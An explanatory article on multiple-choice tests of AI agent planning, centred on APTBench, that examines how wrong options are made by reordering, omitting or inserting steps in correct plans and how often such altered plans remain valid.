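# Multiple-choice tests of agent planning: making wrong options from correct plans and ensuring a single best answer

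## What does it mean to test an agent's planning by multiple choice?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes the model reading files, running commands, calling tools and revising its approach when something fails. Much of this depends on planning, which means deciding what to do and in what order. The direct way to measure planning is to give the agent a task and see whether it finishes. A multiple-choice test is a shortcut in which the tester shows the model several plans, or several possible next steps, and asks it to pick the best.

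A plan is an ordered list of steps meant to reach a stated goal from a stated starting situation. Suppose a researcher wants to check the results of a published machine-learning project on a fresh computer. The plan might be:

- A: clone the repository (copy the project's code onto the computer)
- B: create the environment (a separate space for the software packages the project uses)
- C: install the requirements (put those packages into the environment)
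- D: download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- E: run the evaluation

Some of these steps require others to be done first, and each such requirement is a dependency. C needs A and B, because the list of packages comes with the code and the packages go into the environment. D needs A, because the download script is part of the code. E needs C and D. A plan is valid if the agent can carry out every step in order and doing so achieves the goal, so A-B-C-D-E is valid. We will call this the setup example.

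An agent at work also produces a trajectory, which is a record of its plans, its actions and the result of each action. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. The agent had to find out which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 had attended. It planned to identify the president first, ran a web search, and got the name Badra Gunba. It then searched for Gunba's education. Two of the results listed him as entering Abkhazian State University, and two listed him as graduating from an agrarian university in Saratov. That answered the question, so the agent stopped at its third step.

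### Keys, distractors and two kinds of question

A multiple-choice question gives the model a task and a set of options. The key is the option the question's makers marked as correct, and the distractors are the options meant to be wrong. With one key among *n* options, blind guessing gives a chance score of 1/*n*, which is 25% with four options and about 14% with seven. A score means little unless it is compared with chance. On APTBench's seven-option questions about how to structure a report, the small model Llama 3.2-3B scored 13.8%, no better than guessing, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.3%.

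The options in a whole-plan question are complete plans, such as A-B-C-D-E and altered versions of it. In a next-step question, the agent sees part of a trajectory and chooses the step that should follow. For example, a tester could show the first search and its results from the Abkhazia trajectory, with "search for Gunba's education" as the correct answer.

Writing a complete plan and choosing the next step are different skills, and writing the complete plan seems to be harder. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models freely write both complete plans and the next one to three actions from a half-finished trajectory. Every model did worse on complete plans. GPT-5 got 74.5% of complete plans correct and 77.4% of next steps, while GPT-4o got 19.5% and 57.6%. The gap also appeared when both kinds of task came from the same 300 cases. Next-step questions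 are easier because the model starts from somebody else's history, without the mistakes it would have made itself.

### Why not just run the agent?

The need to test base models is much of the reason for using this format. A base model is a language model that has finished pre-training, in which it learns to continue large amounts of text. It has not yet had the post-training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Developers want to know at this stage whether a model will make a good agent, while they can still change the training data or the design. General tests are a poor guide to this. Qin and colleagues found six models whose base versions scored within two points of each other on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but whose post-trained versions were 30 points apart as agents.

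A base model run as an agent tends to fail before its planning can be tested. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which a verifier (here the project's tests) decides whether the agent has succeeded. Five of the models solved nothing, and Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 20.2%. The base models could not reliably write a well-formed tool call, the exact text that makes a tool run. After post-training, the same six families scored between 38.8% and 80.6%, and the Qwen model came fourth. Yu and colleagues think the Qwen base model's lead came more from familiarity with agent-style text than from coding skill.

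So those zeros mostly measure the interface, and a better interface raises them. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with APTBench, adapted two standard scaffolds, the software that passes text between a model and a computer. Each base model continued a plain-text log whose first three steps came from another model's trajectory, and it got a brief hint if it repeated itself or tried to submit without having edited anything. Six base models then solved 7% to 38% of SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 4% to 39% with the other. Scores also depended heavily on the log's format. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4.3% when the whole exchange had to be in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it could reason in ordinary prose and mark only its commands with tags.

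Only one model appears in both studies, so these results don't show how the five that scored zero would do with the gentler scaffold. Still, the APTBench paper's statement that end-to-end testing of base models is "not feasible" now looks too strong. Full runs also reveal things that fixed questions can't, such as whether a model tests its own edits and what it does after a failed attempt.

Cost is a stronger argument for multiple choice. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, estimate that one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one MMLU question $0.006, about 200 times less. Running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once would therefore cost roughly $600. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Such costs matter to a team that wants to test a model every few days during training.

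The factor of two hundred overstates the saving for planning questions, though, because MMLU questions are short, whereas a question about the next step in a bug fix can include a trajectory of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A fairer comparison from the same price list might be LIFBench, a test with long inputs, at about $0.12 per question. That is still a tenth of the price of an agent run, and there is no test environment to build. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a technical report on a small language model, likewise justifies using APTBench on the base model on the grounds that the benchmark needs neither post-training nor end-to-end runs.

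Written plans are also hard to grade. For the setup example, a model might write a plan that downloads the weights before installing the requirements, or one that combines two steps. Both plans could be fine, but a program that compares them with a reference answer would reject both. Sun and colleagues use another language model as the judge, with a rule that a departure from the reference is not in itself an error if the alternative is feasible and respects the task's constraints. That is sensible, but the scores then depend on how well the judge applies the rule.

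Strict matching has worse problems. One fill-in question in APTBench lists the commands already run, ending with the installation of two packages, omegaconf and PyYAML, and asks for the next command. The only accepted answer installs the requests package. A model that named another package the project also needs would get no credit.

In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to answer with a letter. An APTBench prompt typically contains three solved examples followed by the new question, and ends just after an opening bracket, so that a base model, which can only continue text, just has to add the letter. For their own multiple-choice questions, Yu and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters and take the most probable one as its answer.

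### APTBench

APTBench is the main published example of the approach. Researchers at Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University built it to test a base model's potential as an agent, by converting real tasks and successful trajectories into questions. It has 3,727 questions on software engineering, of which 2,402 are multiple choice, and 2,255 on deep research, of which 1,905 are multiple choice. In deep research, an agent searches the web to answer a query or write a report. For the remaining questions in both fields, the model must complete a text with either the next command or a short final answer.

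| Field | What the model chooses | Kind of question | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | A plan for setting up a repository | Whole-plan | 437 |
| Software engineering | A plan for repairing a failed setup | Whole-plan | 147 |
| Software engineering | The next step in fixing a bug | Next-step | 243 |
| Software engineering | The faulty code, a fix for it, or a test that exposes it | Not about plans | 1,575 |
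| Deep research | The next step in a web search | Next-step | 1,031 |
| Deep research | The structure of a report | Whole-plan | 298 |
| Deep research | A finished report | Not about plans | 214 |
| Deep research | The statements that a web page supports | Not about plans | 362 |

By this count, about half of the multiple-choice questions, 2,156 of 4,307, have plans or next steps as their options. The count includes the repair questions, which the makers file under error handling rather than planning, because their options are also plans. The web-search questions have six options, the questions about report structures have seven, and those about finished reports have four. The questions about web pages offer six statements, of which up to three can be right, so they don't use the single-best-answer format.

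The correct plans for the repository questions come from the written instructions (README files) of 489 research projects. Those for the web-search questions come from trajectories that reached the right answer and that people then checked. Most of the wrong plans are perturbations of the correct plan, made by deliberate changes such as moving, removing or inserting a step.

### One best option among many good plans

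In APTBench, Qin and colleagues use multiple choice to test planning because several plans or actions may be valid, and the format lets them pose a question with a "definite best answer". They say that report structures have no single optimal solution and that web searches often have several plausible next steps. In the Abkhazia example, looking up Gunba's biography after the first search would work about as well as looking up his education.

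But a task can still have other good plans, and none of them can appear as a distractor. The grader no longer has to recognise every good answer, but the question's makers now have to avoid writing a second one. Perturbation makes this harder than it sounds, because a plan that differs from a valid plan by one change may well be valid too. If a distractor is valid, or if the key itself is wrong, the question is invalid. Yu and colleagues found this fault in many of APTBench's questions.

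A question can meet one of two standards for a single best answer. Under exclusive validity, the key is valid and every distractor is invalid. If *V*(*p*) is 1 when plan *p* is valid and 0 otherwise, then *V*(*k*) = 1 for the key *k* and *V*(*d*) = 0 for every distractor *d*. Under strict superiority, several options may be valid, but the key scores higher than every distractor on a criterion stated in the question. If *c*(*p*) is plan *p*'s score on that criterion, then *c*(*k*) > *c*(*d*) for every *d*.

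Writers of medical exams face a similar choice. NBME (2003), a guide to writing exam questions, contrasts true/false items, in which the candidate marks every true option, with items that ask for the single best one. In a true/false item, the candidate has to decide how true an option must be to count as true. Exclusive validity needs a similar cut-off between plans that work and plans that don't. The cut-off is often clear for software, where the evaluation either runs or crashes, but much less clear for the structure of a report. Strict superiority doesn't need a cut-off, but it does need a scale for comparing plans, and it must be clear which scale the model should use.

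APTBench's instructions to the model are inconsistent about whether the right answer is the only valid option or the best one. In the repository questions, the model must choose the "correct" plan, which suggests that only one is valid. In the web-search questions, it must choose the step that is "correct and most reasonable", which suggests both standards. For report structures, it must choose the "best" one, but the instructions don't explain what makes one structure better than another. For finished reports, the instructions list accuracy, readability and logic as criteria, but don't explain how to choose if one report is more accurate and another more readable.

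In the setup example, a distractor can be acceptable under one standard but not the other. A-C-B-D-E is a proper distractor under exclusive validity because it breaks a dependency by installing the requirements before the environment exists. Another plan might clone the repository, list the files in it, and then continue with B, C, D and E. The extra step is useless but harmless, so the plan works and is not an acceptable distractor under exclusive validity. If the question asks for the valid plan with the fewest steps, however, it is a fair distractor, because the key is one step shorter. A-B-D-C-E, which only swaps the download and the installation, is unacceptable under both standards because it works and is as short as the key.

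## How are wrong plans made from a correct one?

Suppose the correct plan is a list of steps *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. Each kind of perturbation should damage the plan in a particular way. Here are six kinds, applied to the setup example.

| Operation | Change to the list | In the setup example | Intended damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder | A step moves to another position, or two steps swap | A-B-C-E-D: the evaluation runs before the weights arrive | Breaks a dependency |
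| Omit | A step *a*ᵢ disappears | A-B-C-E: the evaluation has no weights | Leaves a later step, or the goal itself, without something it needs |
| Insert | A new step *x* goes between *a*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ₊₁ | A-B-C-D-X-E, where X deletes the weights | Undoes or blocks the work of another step |
| Replace | A different step takes the place of *a*ᵢ | D now downloads the training data instead of the weights | Removes what the original step supplied |
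| Change a parameter | *a*ᵢ stays, but one of its details changes | B now creates an environment with a version of Python too old for the packages | Makes the step unsuitable for the rest of the plan |
| Move a sub-step | A sub-step goes from one heading to another | "Download the weights" moves from "Get the files" to "Prepare the software" | Spoils the plan's organisation |

Moving a step is the same as removing it and inserting it elsewhere, and replacing a step is the same as removing it and inserting a different one in its place. Separate names are still useful because spotting each kind of error takes different knowledge. Rejecting a reordered plan requires knowing which steps depend on which, while rejecting a replacement requires knowing what the original step was for. A changed parameter can be especially hard to spot because the steps and their order look correct. Moving a sub-step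 only makes sense in a plan with headings, and it may leave all the steps in an order that works.

Even a short plan can be changed in many ways. The steps of a five-step plan can be put in 119 other orders, any one of the five can be removed, and a new step can be inserted in any of six places. The hard part is finding changes that make the plan wrong.

### Setup plans and repairs

APTBench's setup questions start from the code repositories of papers at three large machine-learning conferences: ICML 2025, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. Qin and colleagues chose recent projects to reduce the risk that models had already seen them in training. A language model, given two prompts, then does most of the work of turning the repositories into questions.

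The first prompt contains the README and an instruction to list all the steps needed to run the project. The model returns two numbered lists, one describing each step in words and the other giving the matching commands, or "None" if there is none. The descriptions become the correct answer, and the commands are used for the benchmark's fill-in questions.

The second prompt casts the model as a "Chaos Engineer" and shows it the correct plan. It asks for two or three flawed plans of each of these kinds:

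- Dependency violation: a step comes before another step that it depends on.
- Critical omission: one or more essential steps are missing.
- Harmful addition: a new step is counterproductive, dangerous or in conflict with other steps.

That gives six to nine flawed plans per repository. They should look like mistakes a user could make by misunderstanding the instructions. The model must renumber the steps so that an omission leaves no gap. It must also state what it changed in each plan so that a reviewer can check it. For the setup example, it might return A-C-B-D-E, A-B-C-E, and a plan that deletes the environment just before the evaluation.

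The prompt requires a shuffle that breaks a dependency, not just any shuffle, so every reordered plan would fail if the model always followed the instruction. But the second prompt includes only the correct plan, without the README or the code, so the model has to guess the dependencies from the descriptions of the steps. It can guess wrong even in the setup example, because the step "download the weights" doesn't mention that the download script comes with the code. In another project, the weights might come straight from a website.

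The model taking the test doesn't see the README either. It has to choose the correct plan using the repository's directory structure and each file's import statements, which name the packages the file uses.

Qin and colleagues call the added steps "redundant" in the main text of their paper, but they ask for harmful ones in the prompt. Only harmful steps make the distractor fair, because a plan that installs the requirements twice still works, whereas one that deletes the environment before the evaluation fails.

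The prompt is the better guide to what the distractors contain, because it is the instruction the model received. But it defines harm loosely. For example, running the installation with full administrator rights could count as dangerous, even though the evaluation might still run well afterwards.

The error-handling questions apply the same method to repairs. They come from the repositories' GitHub issues, public threads where users report problems. Qin and colleagues kept closed issues with more than three responses, at least one of which had a positive number of likes. From the remaining 640 issues, they selected those about setting up the environment. A language model read each thread, decided whether someone had solved the problem, and summarised the most upvoted response as a plan. This produced 147 keys, which the model then perturbed by reordering, omitting and adding steps.

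Repair plans may be harder to make wrong than setup plans. Suppose the evaluation crashes because one package is too new, and the accepted repair is to uninstall it, install an older version and run the evaluation again. The plan still works without the uninstall step, even though that step seems critical, because Python's usual installer removes the newer version when it installs the older one.

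### Research plans

APTBench uses a fixed set of rules to make the wrong options for its questions about report structure. The correct answers come from *Researchy Questions* (2024), a dataset of about 96,000 real search-engine queries that take some research to answer. Each query has a two-level plan of headings with sub-questions under them. Qin and colleagues sampled 300 queries whose plans had more than five steps.

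One of the queries is "why is so much money being printed". Its plan has five headings, which cover what printing money means, who prints it and how much, why they do so, what the effects are, and what the alternatives are. There are 15 sub-questions under these headings. A program turns each such plan into six distractors:

- For two of them, it swaps two headings at random and scrambles the sub-questions under a heading.
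- For another two, it exchanges some sub-questions between two headings.
- For one, it deletes some sub-questions at random.
- For one, it adds extra sub-questions.

The rules don't depend on the content of the headings. Swapping the first and last headings of the money plan makes the report open with alternatives to a policy it hasn't yet explained. Swapping the second and third makes it explain why governments print money before it covers how much they print, which is just as good. The program picks one of the ten possible pairs of the five headings at random.

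Qin and colleagues write that combining the swap with the scramble "ensures errors". But the scramble adds little here, because it hardly matters whether inflation comes before or after exchange rates under the heading on effects.

Swapping sub-questions between headings should be more reliable, since a question about the duties of central banks looks out of place among the effects of printing money. Deleting a sub-question, such as the one on public debt, makes the plan narrower but leaves nothing wrong in what remains. The correct plan is then better only because it is more complete, so it must be strictly better by a stated criterion. Such a criterion is hard to find, and *Researchy Questions* notes that it is "unclear how to define or measure the quality of sub-questions".

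### Next steps

In the web-research questions, the fault has to fit into a single action. Each option pairs a subtask, such as finding out where somebody studied, with a tool call meant to carry it out. The subtask or the tool call can be wrong, or the two can fail to match. A language model receives the original question, its answer, the trajectory so far and the agent's real next action, and writes five wrong actions.

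The instructions depend on whether the agent's real next action was to search, browse (open a web page) or terminate (end the task).

| Fault in the distractor | Real next action: search | Real next action: browse | Real next action: terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a page | An irrelevant page or one already seen | An irrelevant page | Any further page |
| Starts the next subtask too early | Yes | Yes, without opening the page | Not applicable |
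| Ends the task too early | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Searches needlessly | Repeats a search that already gave the answer | Repeats an earlier search | Repeats a search or starts a related one |
| Has the right subtask but the wrong search terms or address | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Has the right subtask but a faulty tool call | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the Abkhazia trajectory, the agent followed its first search by looking up Gunba's education. One distractor might end the task there. A second might search again for the winner of the election, and a third might open an article about the candidates. A fourth could state the right subtask but search for the education of Gunba's opponent, Adgur Ardzinba. A fifth could call a tool named "search_web" when the real one is "web_search".

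The last of these has little to do with planning, because a model could reject it by checking the list of tools without following the research. The instructions for search and browse list six possible kinds of fault but require only five options. The mix can vary from question to question, so two models with the same score may have missed different kinds of fault.

Some of the instructions are meant to prevent bad distractors. For search and browse, they warn that the agent's next action "may not be the only correct one" and tell the model to avoid other correct actions as far as possible, such as the same search in different words. They also forbid options that describe their own fault, such as "ending the task prematurely" instead of "ending the task".

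The instructions for termination keep the rule about wording but omit the warning about other correct actions. That seems a mistake, because checking further can be reasonable at the end of a search. The last search results in the Abkhazia trajectory named two different universities, so a careful researcher might open one of the results before answering, but this would be a fault under the instructions.

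Qin and colleagues made the bug-fixing questions without inventing any distractors. They took successful trajectories from SWE-smith, a collection of software tasks and agents' attempts at them. At each step, the agent writes down its thinking and then acts. The key is a rewritten version of the agent's thinking at the next step, and the distractors come from later steps in the same trajectory. In one published example, the key is to rerun the reproduction script and see whether the bug has gone. The distractors are to correct a method called estimate_type and to check whether the changes affect any other tests.

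This amounts to reordering a trajectory by bringing a later step forward. It takes almost no work, and the distractors are things a real agent did while fixing the same bug. But it works only if a step the agent took later would be wrong now. Setup steps often have to happen in a strict order, but the order of steps in an investigation is more flexible. In the example, an agent could sensibly look for other affected tests before running the script again.

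### APTBench's other questions

The options in the remaining multiple-choice questions aren't plans, but most of the methods for making wrong options also start from something correct. For finished reports, a language model takes a report by a strong commercial research agent and damages its accuracy, logic, readability or coverage of what the user asked for. Each question uses three of these four kinds of damage, chosen at random.

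The instructions require at least two flaws per report in the first three categories. An accuracy flaw might replace an exact figure with "many", and a logical flaw might reverse cause and effect. For missing coverage, the model must make the report fail some of the user's requirements. The damaged report must also be as long as the original, so that length doesn't reveal the answer. The prompt for setup plans has no length rule, although omission tends to shorten a plan and insertion to lengthen it.

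For questions about where a bug is, the wrong options are other pieces of code from the same file. For questions about which web page supports which statement, a language model picks or alters statements so that the page mentions their subject but doesn't support them. For bug fixes and test cases, Qin and colleagues ran other models' attempts and used the ones that failed. Yu and colleagues likewise use actions that models proposed but that failed the project's tests.

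### Rules or a language model?

APTBench uses rules for research plans and a language model for setup plans, so it doesn't compare the two methods on the same task. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison in a test for judges of agents. The judge sees two trajectories for the same task and has to choose the better one. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by agents, including their natural mistakes. 22% are good trajectories that a language model altered slightly, and 8% contain faults inserted by rule.

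The rules can drop a limit on budget or time, corrupt a dependency, introduce an arithmetic mistake or substitute a similar name. The language model works under tighter restrictions. It starts from one of the highest-scoring trajectories and changes only the agent's written text, not the tool calls or their results. It must keep the style the same and introduce one fault, such as the agent still applying a condition that the user has since changed.

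Cost favours rules, but by less than one might expect. A rule can produce thousands of distractors for almost nothing. In APTBench, however, a language model can write six to nine flawed setup plans in one response, which is hardly expensive either. Checking costs more. Wang and colleagues estimate the number of calls to language-model judges as

*C* ≈ *S* × *N* × *J* + *S* × *P* × *J*ₚ

where *S* is the number of tasks, *N* the number of trajectories per task and *J* the number of judges who score each trajectory. *P* is the number of pairs per task, and *J*ₚ the number of judges who compare each finished pair.

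With 1,000 tasks, eight trajectories per task and three judges, scoring takes 24,000 calls. Two pairs per task with one judge each add another 2,000. Making a distractor by rule saves the call that would have written it, but scoring it still takes three calls. If a rule produces more failed distractors that have to be thrown away, it could take more calls overall.

Language models produce more plausible wrong plans than rules do because they can fit a fault into the surrounding text, while a rule may leave obvious signs of editing. Wang and colleagues discard edited trajectories that contradict the recorded tool results in an unintended way, change the user's request, or differ so much in length or format that the choice becomes trivial.

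The faults a model introduces aren't always subtle, though. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), the flawed solutions to 6,000 coding and maths problems have to stay relevant to the problem but be less sound than the originals. The faults in the maths solutions range from arithmetic slips and dropped cases to "content-free reasoning". Content-free reasoning is easy to dismiss, even for a reader who doesn't check the sums and so would miss an arithmetic slip.

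It is harder to judge whether rules or prompts give more control. When the question's makers apply a rule, they know exactly what changed but not whether the change made the plan worse, as with the random swap of headings. They can instead prompt a model to make the plan worse, but then they have to rely on the model to choose a change that does so. A record of the change helps in both cases, because a reviewer can check one altered step instead of comparing two whole plans.

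Rules work better if the program has some information about how the parts fit together. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Programming with Data* to make exam questions for 16 academic disciplines. They extract concepts, the relations between them and chains of reasoning from textbooks and similar documents, then create distractors by reversing a relation, substituting a closely related concept or cutting a chain short. Each edit changes a link that the reasoning uses, so it is more likely than a random edit to affect whether the answer is correct.

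The equivalent for setup plans would be a list of dependencies. If the list showed that step C needs step B, a program could swap the two to make the plan wrong. APTBench's extraction prompt covers steps and commands but not dependencies, so the model that writes the distractors never receives this information.

### Borrowing wrong steps from other plans

Another way to make a wrong option is to use a step that is correct somewhere else. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of instructions for everyday tasks. A language model selected suitable procedures, removed unnecessary steps and corrected the order where needed, so the reference plans are partly the model's work. Three people checked a sample of 200 reference plans, and at least two of them accepted 81.5% of the plans, which leaves nearly a fifth of the sample in doubt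 even without any deliberate errors.

Each procedure supplies five tasks:

- Last step: the model chooses the missing final step from four options.
- Missing step: the model does the same for a gap anywhere in the procedure.
- Incorrect step: a step from another procedure replaces one of the originals, and the model has to find it.
- Reordering: the model restores the order of shuffled steps.
- Next step: the model writes the next step itself, without options.

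To find distractors, Rahmani and colleagues convert every step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close the lists are. For the first two tasks, one distractor is the step from a different task that is most similar to the missing one. Another comes from the same category and resembles the whole procedure, and the last is chosen the same way from a different category. For the incorrect-step task, the replacement always comes from the same category, so that it can't be identified by an unrelated topic.

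One of the procedures makes cake flour by replacing two tablespoons of a cup of all-purpose flour with cornstarch and sifting the mixture five times. If the cornstarch step is missing, a good distractor might be a step from another baking recipe that adds a different powder. Borrowed steps should read naturally because people wrote the original instructions, and nobody has to invent a mistake.

The step most similar to the correct one is a tempting distractor, but it may also be a correct answer. Rahmani and colleagues describe these distractors as the same action with different parameters or at a different level of detail. A different quantity of cornstarch could ruin the flour, but a more detailed description of the sifting could be just as good as the original.

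Gemini 3 Flash had the best scores for choosing the missing last step (78.8%) and finding the incorrect step (71.1%). The best score for reordering was lower, at 63.0% for GPT-5.6-sol, but reordering is also harder to get right by chance. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time. A procedure of four steps, the median length, has 24 possible orders, so a random order is right about 4% of the time.

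The reordering score also counts only the reference order as correct, so A-B-D-C-E would be a mistake in the setup example. GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 86.8% for procedures with two steps to 33.1% for those with nine or more. Some of that drop may come from marking other good orders wrong, since longer procedures can have more of them.

### Breaking exactly one constraint

*TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) takes the idea of a controlled fault furthest. It has 6,000 visual puzzles of ten kinds, and each puzzle has one correct picture and four distractors. A program makes every distractor from the correct picture, and each distractor is meant to violate exactly one constraint.

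The mazes come closest to planning. Some have several layers connected by portals, and the solution is a path from the start to the exit. A wrong path may go through a wall, change layers without a portal, have a gap or end at the wrong exit. Otherwise it looks like the correct path, so the model has to check the details. If a model often chose paths through walls but never ones with gaps, its developers could tell which constraint it was missing. Medeiros reports no results from models, so nobody has yet shown that this works in practice.

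The design doesn't suit every puzzle. Two of the ten tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether two networks have the same structure, and the only fault listed for them is the opposite answer. One edit can also break more than one constraint. In the logic puzzles, each symbol must appear once in every row and column, so changing one square of a finished grid to another symbol from the puzzle makes both its row and its column wrong.

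The same thing happens with plans. Let *v*(*p*) be the number of dependencies that plan *p* breaks. The dependency "C needs B" is broken if C appears in the plan without B before it. A TACIT-style distractor would break exactly one dependency, so *v*(*p*) = 1.

| Altered plan | Change | What breaks | *v*(*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-C-B-D-E | Swap B and C | C needs B | 1 |
| A-B-C-E-D | Swap D and E | E needs D | 1 |
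| A-B-C-E | Omit D | E needs D | 1 |
| B-C-D-E | Omit A | C needs A; D needs A | 2 |
| B-C-D-E-A | Move A to the end | C needs A; D needs A | 2 |
| A-B-C-D | Omit E | No dependency, but the plan never reaches the goal | 0 |
| A-B-C-D-X-E | Insert X, which deletes the weights | No dependency, but the evaluation fails | 0 |

The plans A-B-C-E-D and A-B-C-E break the same dependency, the first by putting D after E and the second by leaving D out. If a model regularly rejected the first but accepted the second, it would seem to detect misplaced steps more easily than missing ones. It would be harder to tell why a model accepted B-C-D-E, because that plan breaks two dependencies.

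The last two rows show errors that a program can't detect from a list of dependencies alone. The list is enough to produce reorderings and omissions that break a chosen dependency. But the program also needs the goal to detect that omitting E ruins the plan, and a description of what each step changes to detect the harm in X.

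## When is an altered plan still a right answer?

An altered plan is still a right answer if it is valid, even if the test writer intended it as a distractor. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2024) defines a plan as valid if each step's preconditions are met when it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal.

### Plans with several right orders

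Dependencies between steps fix the order of some pairs and leave others free. A partial-order plan specifies the order of only some pairs of steps. Bäckström (2011), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, counts such a plan as valid only if every full ordering consistent with it works.

His example is a factory that assembles toy cars. Mounting the wheels takes five steps: move the wheels to a workstation, pressurise the air container, inflate the tyres, move the chassis to the workstation, and mount the wheels. The first two steps can go in either order, and the chassis can arrive at any of four points before the mounting, so 2 × 4 = 8 orders work.

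The setup example has a little less freedom. Its five steps make ten pairs, and the dependencies fix seven of them, some directly and some through a step in between. The free pairs are A and B, B and D, and C and D. E always comes last, because it needs C and D, which between them need everything else. The remaining orders are easy to count:

- If A comes first, B must still come before C, and D can go anywhere. This gives A-B-C-D-E, A-B-D-C-E and A-D-B-C-E.
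- If B comes first, A must come next, because C and D both need it. C and D can then go in either order, which gives B-A-C-D-E and B-A-D-C-E.

So five of the 120 possible orders are valid. Noor and Siddiqui measure this freedom with flex, the share of pairs of steps that can go in either order. Flex is 3/10 for the setup example. It ranges from 0, when every step needs the one before it and only one order works, to 1, when all five steps are unrelated and all 120 orders work.

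### How often does a random reordering still work?

Only four of the 119 other orders are valid in the setup example, which makes reordering look like a safe way to produce distractors. But it depends on how the question's makers reorder the steps. Suppose a method can produce *m* different altered plans, of which *v* are valid, and the makers pick three at random. The chance that at least one of the three is valid is

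*P* = 1 − C(*m* − *v*, 3) / C(*m*, 3)

where C(*m*, 3) is the number of ways to pick three things out of *m*.

| Method | Possible distractors | Still valid | Chance that three distractors include a valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring steps | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Swap any two steps | 10 | 2 | 53% |
| Move one step to another place | 16 | 3 | 49% |
| Shuffle all the steps | 119 | 4 | 10% |

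For swaps of any two steps, *P* = 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. With swaps of neighbouring steps, at least one distractor will always be a correct plan, because the question needs three distractors and only two of the four possible swaps make the plan fail.

Swapping two neighbouring steps changes the order of only that pair, so the plan stays correct if those steps can go in either order. Swapping steps further apart also changes their order relative to the steps between them. In the plan A-B-C-D-E, B and D can go in either order, but swapping them gives A-D-C-B-E, which puts C before B even though C depends on B. A full shuffle reverses five of the ten pairs on average, and the plan fails if even one of the reversed pairs had a required order.

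In this example, subtler reorderings are more likely to leave the plan correct. This is a problem for test writers, because subtle changes also make the most tempting distractors. The toy-car plan is similar. It still works after two of the four possible swaps of neighbouring steps, two of the ten possible swaps of any two steps, and seven of the 119 possible reorderings.

Real plans can be looser still. One of the plans that Qin and colleagues extracted from a README has seven steps:

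1. Set up the environment and install the packages.
2. Download the pretrained models and reference data.
3. Generate training data for CIFAR-10, a set of small images.
4. Generate training data for Stable Diffusion, an image generator.
5. Train the project's method, LD3, on the CIFAR-10 data.
6. Score Stable Diffusion with the default settings.
7. Score Stable Diffusion with custom settings.

Judging by these descriptions, step 1 has to come first, step 2 has to come second, and step 5 has to come after step 3. With no other constraints, there are 60 valid orders. Four of the six swaps of neighbouring steps give a valid order, as do seven of the 21 swaps of any two steps. Three options, each made by swapping a random pair of steps, would include at least one valid plan about 73% of the time, compared with 3.5% for three options made by shuffling all the steps. The project's code may contain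 dependencies missing from the descriptions, so the true number of valid orders could be lower.

These odds apply to random edits. A model following APTBench's prompt would avoid the harmless reorderings if it could identify the dependencies, but there is some reason to doubt that models can. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) cites a finding by Lal and colleagues that language models barely beat chance at predicting which of two steps comes first. Reordering independent steps also changed the models' answers when it should have made no difference. Those models are older, and newer ones may do better. A program can also check the dependencies if somebody has written them down.

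However, a small change can break a plan when a larger one doesn't. In an example from Noor and Siddiqui, a lift takes one passenger from the second floor to the third and another from the first floor to the second. The plan has nine steps, such as moving down one floor or letting a passenger board, and swapping any two neighbouring steps breaks it. But each passenger is served by a block of four steps that starts and ends with the lift on the second floor, so the plan still works if the two blocks are swapped and the lift carries the other passenger first.

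If the question writers worked out the dependencies from which steps prepare for which in the original plan, a plan that served the second passenger first would seem to break several of them, even though it would still deliver both passengers. The same could happen with a setup plan that installs and tests two separate programs, one after the other, in the same working folder.

### Missing steps

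Removing a step makes a good distractor only if the plan needed that step. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) calls a step redundant if the plan is still valid without it. In one set of hiking problems, 55% of the steps in an automatic planner's plans were redundant. That is an extreme case from a planner built for speed, but people also write instructions with steps that some readers can skip.

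Each step in the setup example is necessary under the dependencies given in the example. On a real computer, a step could be unnecessary for two reasons. The starting situation may already provide what the step supplies, as when the weights come with the repository and don't need to be downloaded. Or a later step may do the same work. Some evaluation scripts download any missing weights, and with such a script A-B-C-E is a good plan.

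The question therefore needs to describe the starting situation. "A fresh computer" rules out weights left over from another project, but it doesn't specify whether Python is installed or whether the computer has the right graphics hardware. The folders and import statements in APTBench's setup questions give some idea of what the project contains, but they don't describe the computer.

The goal can also be unclear. The prompt used to extract a plan from a README is for every step necessary to run the project, but the test question is about the correct plan to set up the environment for running it. For LD3, a plan without step 7 sets up the environment as well as the original. Even if the goal is to run everything, step 4 seems unnecessary, since no later step uses the training data for Stable Diffusion.

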